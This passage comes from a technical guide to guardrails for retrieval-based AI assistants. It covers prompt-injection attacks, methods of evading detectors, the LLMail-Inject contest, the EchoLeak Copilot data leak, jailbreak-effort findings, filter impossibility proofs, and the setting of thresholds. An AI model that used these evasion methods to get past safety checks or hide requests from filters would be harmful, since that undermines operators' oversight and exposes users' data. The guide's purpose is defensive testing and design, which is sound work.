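Letting the checker use its own knowledge is only a partial remedy. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested a method meant to balance evidence against what a model already knows. With GPT-4o-mini, the method judged 67.1% of claims correctly when the evidence was correct and 55.4% when it was incorrect. A model also cannot use its own knowledge to catch a false page about a private company's leave policy, because it has no knowledge of that policy.

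An accurate, well-supported answer can still disclose private data to the wrong person. Tom's salary may be harmless in his own chat, but Alice has no right to see it. A filter on the answer might catch the disclosure, but checking permissions at retrieval is more reliable.

Safe text can also lack support in the retrieved sources. If a user mentions chest pain while asking about sick leave, the assistant may advise them to call an ambulance. No leave policy would mention this, so a strict groundedness check could delete the advice. Operators should therefore exempt refusals and emergency advice from groundedness repair but still check them for harm.

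## How guardrails are evaded

A guardrail has to detect certain content, such as a harmful question, a planted instruction or a colleague's salary. To evade it, an attacker needs text that the guardrail allows and the model still acts on. Attackers can find such text in several ways, each of which needs a different fix.

### Weaknesses in the checks

Sometimes a check and the model process the same text differently. For example, a large model may decode an unusual encoding that a small classifier treats as noise. As with hidden text, operators should give both the same cleaned text and remove any markers that could be mistaken for the system's own formatting.

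An attacker can also split a harmful request across several messages or documents that are each harmless alone. A detector that screens them one at a time cannot detect a meaning that emerges only when the model combines them. The system therefore also needs to check the retrieved passages together and the conversation as a whole.

Other attacks succeed because the guardrail lacks the context needed to recognise the harmful meaning. Anthropic's exchange classifier judges the question and answer together for this reason, though Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised answers are recognisable without the question.

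Planted documents that resemble ordinary ones are especially hard to screen. Work emails are full of requests, and a planted request may use the same words as a genuine one. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) suggest checking whether an instruction is addressed to the user or to the assistant, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the action. These checks won't help with planted pages that contain only false facts.

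Finally, an attacker who knows which filter is in use can try variations until one passes, without understanding why it works. Operators can limit the number of tries, retrain the filter on attacks that succeeded, and hide which check blocked a text. The drawback of the last measure is that employees whose harmless questions are refused also get no explanation.

### Attacks that cause refusals

Some attackers may want the system to give no answer. A company could try to stop an assistant from quoting a critical review by planting text that makes the topic look dangerous, or by adding a comment to the review page that sets off the injection detector. Maskey and colleagues measured high refusal rates with harmful passages, which suggests that this could work. A test that counts only harmful answers would record the attack as a success for the guardrail.

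Lowering a detector's threshold, the usual response to evasion, makes it easier for an attacker to force refusals. A better response is to drop the flagged passage and answer from the others. If the attacker has added text to a genuine page, the system can remove that text or send the page to a reviewer. The operator should also track refusals by topic, since a sudden rise on one subject may be the only sign of an attack.

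### A contest against known defences

LLMail-Inject was a public contest that measured how well several defences withstand attackers who know about them. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants sent 461,640 emails to try to manipulate a simulated email assistant. An email succeeded if the assistant retrieved it, the defences missed it, and the assistant then sent a message that the user had not requested. In the hardest scenario, that message had to contain a figure from someone else's email.

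Abdelnabi and colleagues told participants how the defences worked and which stages each attempt had passed. There were four defences, used singly and together:

- A text classifier from Microsoft looked for injections.
- TaskTracker compared the model's internal activity before and after it processed the emails, to detect a shift away from the user's task.
- Spotlighting marked the emails as data and told the model not to follow instructions in them.
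- A language-model judge decided whether an email contained an injection.

Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first phase succeeded. Evading detection partly conflicted with controlling the assistant. The assistant tried to send a message in about 19% of the cases that the defences detected, but in only 4% of those they missed.

The first column of figures below covers the hardest scenario with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The second averages all scenarios in the first phase. The last two give the share of working attacks that each detector caught when the researchers reran it after the contest.

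| Defence | Teams that succeeded (%) | Attempts before first success | Caught, phase 1 (%) | Caught, phase 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0 | 89 | 60.4 | 42.5 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9 | | | |
| TaskTracker | 44.0 | 159 | 76.1 | 89.6 |
| Language-model judge | 31.8 | 506 | 99.4 | 96.5 |
| All together | 16.6 | | 99.8 | |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attacks, yet almost a third of the teams beat it. Repeated attempts explain much of this, because misses add up over attempts just as false alarms add up over documents. A judge that misses 0.6% of attacks has a 95% chance of missing at least one of 500 independent attempts. This figure is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and an email that evades the judge must still control the assistant. Still, a detection rate means little without an estimate of how many times an attacker can try. The contest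 did not penalize failed attempts, whereas an operator who receives hundreds of flagged emails from one sender can block that sender.

Combining the defences helped most. In the second phase, which used stronger versions of several defences, nobody beat the full combination protecting GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed many things at once, so it is unclear which change was responsible. In the rerun, the detectors raised no false alarms on the organisers' synthetic emails, but the sample of about 300 was too small to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 1%.

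### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Most benchmarks contain a fixed list of attacks, often built from a few templates. Developers can tune a defence until it handles that list, or train on similar examples, but an attacker can try something else. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails to models that had not taken part, with no detector protecting them, and counted how often the assistant took the unauthorised action.

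| Model | Attacks that succeeded on earlier benchmarks (%) | Contest attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 to 22 | 58.0 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Under 5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | At most 0.2 | 22.8 |

Meta trained SecAlign to resist prompt injection. None of the three is a current model. The last column does not give the chance that a new attacker's first email would work. In the contest's first phase, only about 11% of submissions got the assistant to try to send a message, so the replayed emails were probably selected from the stronger ones. But nobody had adapted them to the new models, as a real attacker could.

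The text classifier's results are more direct evidence that attackers adapted. The same version caught 60.4% of working attacks from the first phase and 42.5% of those from the second, when a blocklist had forced participants to find new wording. TaskTracker's detection rate rose between the phases, so adapting to one kind of detector doesn't necessarily defeat another. This is a reason to combine detectors that use different evidence, such as a text classifier and a monitor of the model's internal activity.

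A language model can also write new attacks based on old ones. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort successful attack emails into 12 families of technique, then write 500 new emails based on those families. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. The researchers did not try to improve the emails that failed, so these rates are not upper limits.

### Attacks designed for a model without documents

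An and colleagues tested whether attacks on a model without retrieval still work once the system retrieves documents. For each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they took 50 harmful questions that the model refused both with and without retrieval. They then ran two automated methods five times each per question, using the model's internals to find text that would make the model comply when added to the question.

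The attacks usually worked on Llama without retrieved documents. Most failed with retrieval, whether the system retrieved few documents or many. The pattern was the same for Mistral, but the gap was smaller. Readable attacks transferred slightly better than nonsense strings.

This gives operators little reassurance. When the researchers instead tuned the attacks with retrieved documents in the prompt, the attacks had a high success rate as long as those documents stayed the same. In the full system, the added text also changed the search query, so the retriever returned different documents and some attacks failed. Attacks tuned with documents still did better than those tuned without them. The protection therefore came largely from the attack text changing the search results, and a system that searched with a cleaned-up version of the question might lose it.

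The experiment also covered only questions that the models refused at first. Retrieval had already made both models answer more harmful questions when a user asked them plainly, without an attack. The attackers could not change the collection, so the experiment did not test planted documents.

### How much effort an attack takes

Some testers measure how long experts need to break a safeguard, since determined experts often succeed eventually. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes tests of leading companies' safeguards against misuse. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, for every system they had tested.

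Getting answers about biological misuse took 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. A publicly known attack was enough for the first model, but the second required a new one. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, Davies (2025) reports that getting past safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Policies on fraud or staff pay have rarely received as much work as those on biological weapons, so their protection would probably last closer to 10 minutes. Davies also reports that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so operators can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to manipulate.

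More recent tests also found large differences between developers' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, reports on attempts to make four models assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each bypassed for less than $300.

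### A flaw in a deployed assistant

EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let an outsider's email bypass file access limits, shows how several weaknesses can combine in a real product. The victim did not have to click anything. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), the email looked innocent but contained hidden instructions, which Copilot followed when it processed the victim's mail. Copilot could then collect internal data and conceal where the instructions had come from.

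The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes Microsoft's description of the flaw as a command injection that could disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation, which is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the flaw had not affected customers.

Microsoft was slow to repair the flaw, which Aim Security found and reported in January 2025. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered related problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft completed the patch that month. Gruss said that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points, but that the system offered attackers too many routes.

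Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, attributes this kind of leak to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, even if every detector misses the email. An assistant like Alice's needs the private data, so it is often easiest for the operator to remove the way to send data out, for example by blocking links and images that point to addresses outside the company.

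Microsoft has since disclosed other vulnerabilities in its assistants. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records a command injection flaw in Word Copilot, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) covers another possible leak.

### A theoretical limit on filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, no filter can stop every attack while passing nearly all innocent prompts. Their main result applies to filters that run significantly faster than the model and have no access to its internals, even if the filter's developers can query the model during training. Small classifiers that guard large models usually meet these conditions.

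The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create and slow to solve. In the classic version, the solver must compute

$$f(n,r)=r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes, $r$ is a random number and $t$ sets the difficulty. As far as cryptographers know, anyone without the primes has to square the number $t$ times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. Someone who knows the primes $p$ and $q$ can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

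In a toy example, $n=7\times 11=77$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The solver has to square ten times. The puzzle's creator divides $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by $6\times 10=60$, gets a remainder of 4, and computes the answer, $2^4=16$. With large primes and a large $t$, the creator still finishes almost at once, while the solver may need hours.

Ball and colleagues lock an encrypted harmful request with a puzzle that takes time to solve, and hide it in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. They construct a model that has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A faster filter can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

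Further theorems cover other filters. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

| What the filter does | Main assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those significantly faster than the model |
| Blocks prompts when attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | All efficient filters |
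| Blocks prompts when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
| Blocks answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even those slower than the model |
| Rewrites prompts | A watermark can survive the rewriting | Efficient filters limited to those edits |

Most cryptographers accept the first three assumptions, although no one has proved any of them. A quantum computer could break the version of the puzzle shown here, but researchers have built other versions on problems that may resist quantum computers.

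The main objection to these theorems is that they prove only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model behaves in a contrived way, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum contract. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces a model that solves hidden puzzles. The more realistic danger is a milder form of the same gap, in which a large model can decode a disguised request that its small filter cannot.

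The result on answers also relies on an unusual definition of harm, in which an answer counts as harmful because of a hidden message that no efficient filter can detect. Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is easy when harm is easy to recognise, as it often is with weapon instructions. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

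Several defences remain possible. The theorems do not cover methods that use the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probe or the decoding methods that score hidden states, though this doesn't prove that those methods are secure. The first theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model rather than replace it with the filter. Imperfect filters can still stop most attacks, as the email contest showed. Permission checks at retrieval protect Tom's payslip even from a prompt that no filter can detect.

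## Setting thresholds and testing the whole system

The protection a system gets from imperfect checks depends on their thresholds and how they work together, and an operator can learn how good it is only by testing that system. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations in one hand-picked set but only 54% of the injections in AgentDojo, while wrongly blocking about 10% of harmless items in each.

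### A test procedure

The test needs three groups of questions: ordinary ones from the system's own traffic, ones that break the written policy, and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to dispose of a toxic solvent. The documents should come from the operator's own collection and retriever.

1. Switch off the guardrails and run every question without documents, then with them. Keep the retrieved text.
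2. Add one safeguard and rerun everything. Record how many harmful answers disappear and how many harmless questions the system now refuses. Do the same for each of the other safeguards.
3. Run all the safeguards together.
4. Have at least two judge models label the answers, since judges often disagree, and have people read a sample that includes the disagreements.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a check's detection rate. If the check catches 90 of 100 harmful questions, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. Checking labels by hand matters most for refusals. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared a judge model with human annotators, the model and the annotators agreed on 95% to 96% of labels for accuracy, but on only 85% of labels that separated safety refusals from other kinds of response.

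The harmful questions should vary in wording as well as subject. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, plain and indirect versions. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard caught 55% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 26% of those Gemma answered. Catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds little, so the test should count harmful answers that reach the user as well as flagged queries.

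Training can narrow this gap. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, it caught 89% of the indirect test requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%.

### What an alarm means at scale

Suppose a system receives 100,000 queries, of which 100 are harmful. If $\pi$ is the harmful share, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

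$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The first two rows below are for an invented check. The other two apply rates from *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify emails and then recalibrated the classifier's threshold.

| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful queries caught | Harmless queries flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
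| Invented check | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Same, with fewer false positives | 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, before calibration | 93.8% | 4.0% | 94 | 3,996 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after calibration | 87.5% | 0.8% | 88 | 799 | 10% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, eleven of every twelve alarms are false. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alarm would need 36 hours to review them all, compared with less than five hours at a rate of 0.05%.

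Such a low rate is achievable for a policy as narrow as Cunningham and colleagues', because few harmless conversations resemble requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Their final system flagged only 0.05% of all traffic. Lowering the rate usually means detecting fewer harmful queries. In this traffic, the calibration in the last row would prevent about 3,200 false alarms and miss about six more harmful queries.

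### Choosing the threshold

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to set a threshold. The first maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. This method suits a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but not the traffic above, where one percentage point of detection is one query and one percentage point of false positives is 999. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every harmful example in the test set but does not guarantee that new ones will be caught, and a single mislabelled example could push the threshold very low.

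An operator can instead start from the number of false alarms it can tolerate. Conformal calibration, the method that Bista and colleagues used, turns that number into a threshold. In its standard form, the operator scores $n$ harmless queries, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-f)\rceil$$

as the threshold. If a new harmless query comes from the same mix as the sample, its score is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions among the others, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most $f$. For a rate of 0.05%, the operator needs at least 1,999 harmless queries, because with fewer $k$ is larger than $n$.

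The promised false-alarm rate does not hold when the traffic changes. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from one public collection of chats, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another. In the example, a 3.6% rate would mean about 3,600 false alarms instead of 999.

Some guards leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. When false positives were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. Smoother scores can still be unreliable as probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of another guard, LLaDA-Guard. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance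 of harm, and developers have to use labelled data to set the threshold.

The best threshold for a check on its own may not be the best for the system, since the model also refuses some queries. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) makes this point about the Jev classifier, which separated harmful from harmless prompts best at a threshold of 0.60. The threshold's measured effect also depends on the test set. The system answered few of the blatantly harmful prompts in AdvBench over a wide range of thresholds, but it answered many more of the harmful prompts in XSTest as the threshold rose. An operator who tested only with AdvBench would conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

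### Two checks that miss the same queries

If the operator adds a second check with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, the combined rates depend on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

| Rule | Harmful missed, independent errors | Harmless flagged, independent errors | Harmful missed, identical errors | Harmless flagged, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 999 | 10 | 999 |
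| Block if either check flags | 1 | 1,988 | 10 | 999 |
| Block only if both flag | 19 | 10 | 10 | 999 |

Real checks fall between these extremes. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of harmful queries that the checks miss, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With two 10% miss rates, this is $0.01+0.09\rho$.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such overlaps on 560 dangerous actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. In the example above, the corresponding correlation of about 0.43 would leave five harmful queries instead of one. A judge and a set of 174 text-matching rules both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4%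 expected from independent errors.

Improving one check doesn't always improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges had already caught every relevant action that the new rules caught. Rules also work only on the subjects they were written for. The original set missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems and similar software. Yang didn't test attacks adapted to the checks, and tested actions rather than answers from documents, so the exact overlaps may not carry over to retrieval systems.

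Adding a check also adds false alarms, so a fair comparison holds the total false-alarm rate fixed. Karne found that the best pair of monitors let through 108 of 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, while the best single monitor let through 153. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 1% for the single monitor. When pairs and single monitors were both limited to 1%, no pair that blocked a request if either monitor flagged it beat the best single monitor.

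Safeguards can also interfere with each other, for example when one rewrites the prompt that the next one receives. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, and asked 100 harmless questions. The model alone refused 8. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the questions were refused with at least one of them, but the system with all seven refused 83. Without the strongest safeguard, attacks on the other six succeeded for 57% of harmful requests, more than the 47% that the separate tests had suggested. The whole system therefore has to be tested as users will encounter it, in addition to the separate tests that measure each safeguard's contribution.

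### When documents cause refusals

Harmful text in retrieved documents can make the model refuse a legitimate question before any guardrail acts. Maskey and colleagues tested this with questions from medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a mixed category. Each question came with three, five or seven passages, in various mixtures of harmful and harmless text.

Llama's refusal rate was 53.4% overall but varied widely with the passages and the subject. Harmless passages alone had little effect, while mixing in harmful ones could double the rate. Going from three passages to seven in the same mixture increased refusals by about 20% to 25%. Since harmless passages had little effect, the amount of harmful text seems to matter more than length. Llama refused chemistry questions most often, followed by medicine and law, and was least affected in cybersecurity and the mixed category.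 Qwen's few refusals were mainly in finance. An operator therefore can't assume a model that works well on an IT help desk will be as useful in a hospital.

The researchers then tried to undo the refusals by steering the model's hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for harmless questions that the model answered, did the same for harmless questions that it refused, and took the difference:

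$$v=\bar h_{\text{answered}}-\bar h_{\text{refused}},\qquad \tilde h_t=h_t+\alpha v$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state in one layer at token $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding $v$ at every token moves the model towards the state in which it answers. Without retraining, Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions fell from 53.4% to 4.3%, and Qwen's fell from 4.7% to zero.

Maskey and colleagues did not report how often the model refused harmful questions after steering, and a vector that made it answer everything would have scored just as well. They also chose the steering layer and strength using part of the test set, which probably inflated their results. Before using the method, an operator would need to rerun the harmful questions with the same documents.

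Screening out harmful passages is a simpler remedy, but it does not suit collections such as a toxicology library, where users need those passages. Adding warnings to the prompt may make over-refusal worse. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026), which tested an assistant for recordings of brain activity, lists extra restrictions in the context as a possible cause of over-refusal, but the differences it found were small and could also be due to chance.

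Retraining the guard on harmless prompts that sound dangerous is another obvious remedy, but it can make the guard miss more harmful requests. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on ordinary harmless prompts and on harmful requests in their original wording. The guard then caught 42% of the indirect test requests that Gemma answered. Adding 1,350 harmless prompts that sound dangerous to the training data cut this to 4%. Many of those prompts were indirect, and the guard had apparently learned that indirect wording is safe. This drop did not occur when the training data also included harmful requests in indirect wording.

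### The time and cost budget

If three checks take 50, 120 and 200 milliseconds, they add 370 milliseconds when run in sequence but only 200 when run in parallel. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), recommends running independent checks in parallel for this reason. It also advises load-testing with the guardrails on, because operators often give them less computing capacity than the main model, and they then fall behind first in busy periods.

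Running the checks in parallel doesn't remove rare delays. If each of the three checks is independently slow for 1% of queries, about 3% of queries will wait for at least one slow check.

A query check can also run while the system generates the answer, as in TrueFoundry's software for managing AI models. The system then has to hold back the answer until the check passes, and it wastes compute on blocked queries. When a check needs a lot of compute, running a lighter check first saves more because the heavier one runs less often.

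### When a check fails or times out

The operator has to decide what happens to a text when its check crashes or takes too long. A system that "fails open" lets the text through, and one that "fails closed" blocks it. If 1% of the query checks in the example time out at random, failing closed blocks 999 harmless queries, as many as the check itself wrongly flags. Failing open lets about one more harmful query through, but could let through many more if attackers can cause the timeouts.

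Products differ in whether they block or allow a request by default when a guardrail can't return a result, and some defaults are easy to misread. According to the documentation of Fiddler, a company that sells AI monitoring software, its guardrail blocks the request if the service is unreachable but lets it through if a check inside the service times out. penserai's *LLM Guardrails* describes a system that blocks by default, gives the failure as the reason and counts such cases separately. According to *Guardrails*, the documentation of a retrieval application, the application's query check deliberately lets queries through if it fails, so that an outage doesn't stop all traffic.

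The system should handle failures differently depending on the check. Permission checks and filters for personal data should fail closed because a leak can't be reversed, while a filter that only keeps users on topic can fail open. If the injection detector fails, the system can leave out the unchecked documents. If the answer check fails, it can replace the written answer with links to the documents Alice is allowed to open.

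### Logs and appeals

To explain a bad answer or refusal, an operator needs to know what the system did at each step. A useful log entry contains the query, the retrieved documents and their versions, each check's score, threshold and running time, the policy version, and the final action. It should also record whether a check failed and which model actually responded. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but the provider used Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call. Because the log contains private questions and documents, it needs access limits and its own deletion date.

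Users should be able to ask a person to review a refusal without guessing which rule they broke. The reviewer can release the answer, correct the label and add the question to the test set. Reviewers will learn little about missed harm from appeals, because a user who gets a harmful answer on request has no reason to complain. They will also learn little from random samples. In the example, 10 of the 98,911 queries that pass the check are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.1 harmful queries on average. Reviewers will find more by reading queries that scored just below the threshold.

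Some operators need their own way to appeal, because their provider imposes a filter. In a May 2026 forum post under *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems*, a customer reported that Microsoft had rejected an application for modified guardrails. One post doesn't show how common this is, but an operator in a sensitive field, such as psychiatry, should find out before choosing a provider whether it will modify its filter.

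### When to retest

The operator should retest the whole system after changing the model, because a new model can change the answers, the refusals and the results of any check run on its output. After a change of retriever or a large addition to the collection, the operator should repeat the comparison with and without documents and remeasure the document screen's false positives. A new policy requires new labels, at least for borderline questions, before the operator can set its threshold.

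Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with* (He, 2026) reports that a model on Microsoft's Azure service began refusing even the message "hi", although nobody had changed the code or the prompt. Running a small fixed set of questions every day would reveal such a change within a day. The table lists other common symptoms and what to test next.

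| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers appear only when documents are present | On-topic documents weaken the model's refusals | Rerun the questions with no documents and with random ones |
| The query check misses questions it caught in testing | It receives the documents along with the query | Measure its flip rate |
| Most alarms are false | Harmful queries are rarer than in the test, or the traffic has changed | Reset the threshold on recent harmless queries |
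| A second check barely reduces misses | Both checks miss the same queries | Count the shared misses, then try a check that uses different evidence |
| Each safeguard works alone, but together they refuse too much | One safeguard changes what another receives | Remove one at a time from the full system |
| Refusals rise on one subject | Harmful or planted text has entered the collection | Remove the suspect passages and rerun the refused questions |
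| Refusals rise everywhere, with no known change | The provider has changed the model or its filter | Run the fixed question set and compare the logged versions |
| Harmful text gets through at busy times | Checks time out and fail open | Load-test with the guardrails on and count the timeouts |
| Answers omit facts that are in the collection | The document screen drops harmless passages | Rerun without the screen and read what it dropped |
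| Answers lose correct sentences | The groundedness check rejects supported claims | Check a sample of deletions by hand |
| An answer is wrong but its sources support it | A page is outdated or planted | Trace the claim to its page and check who wrote it and when |
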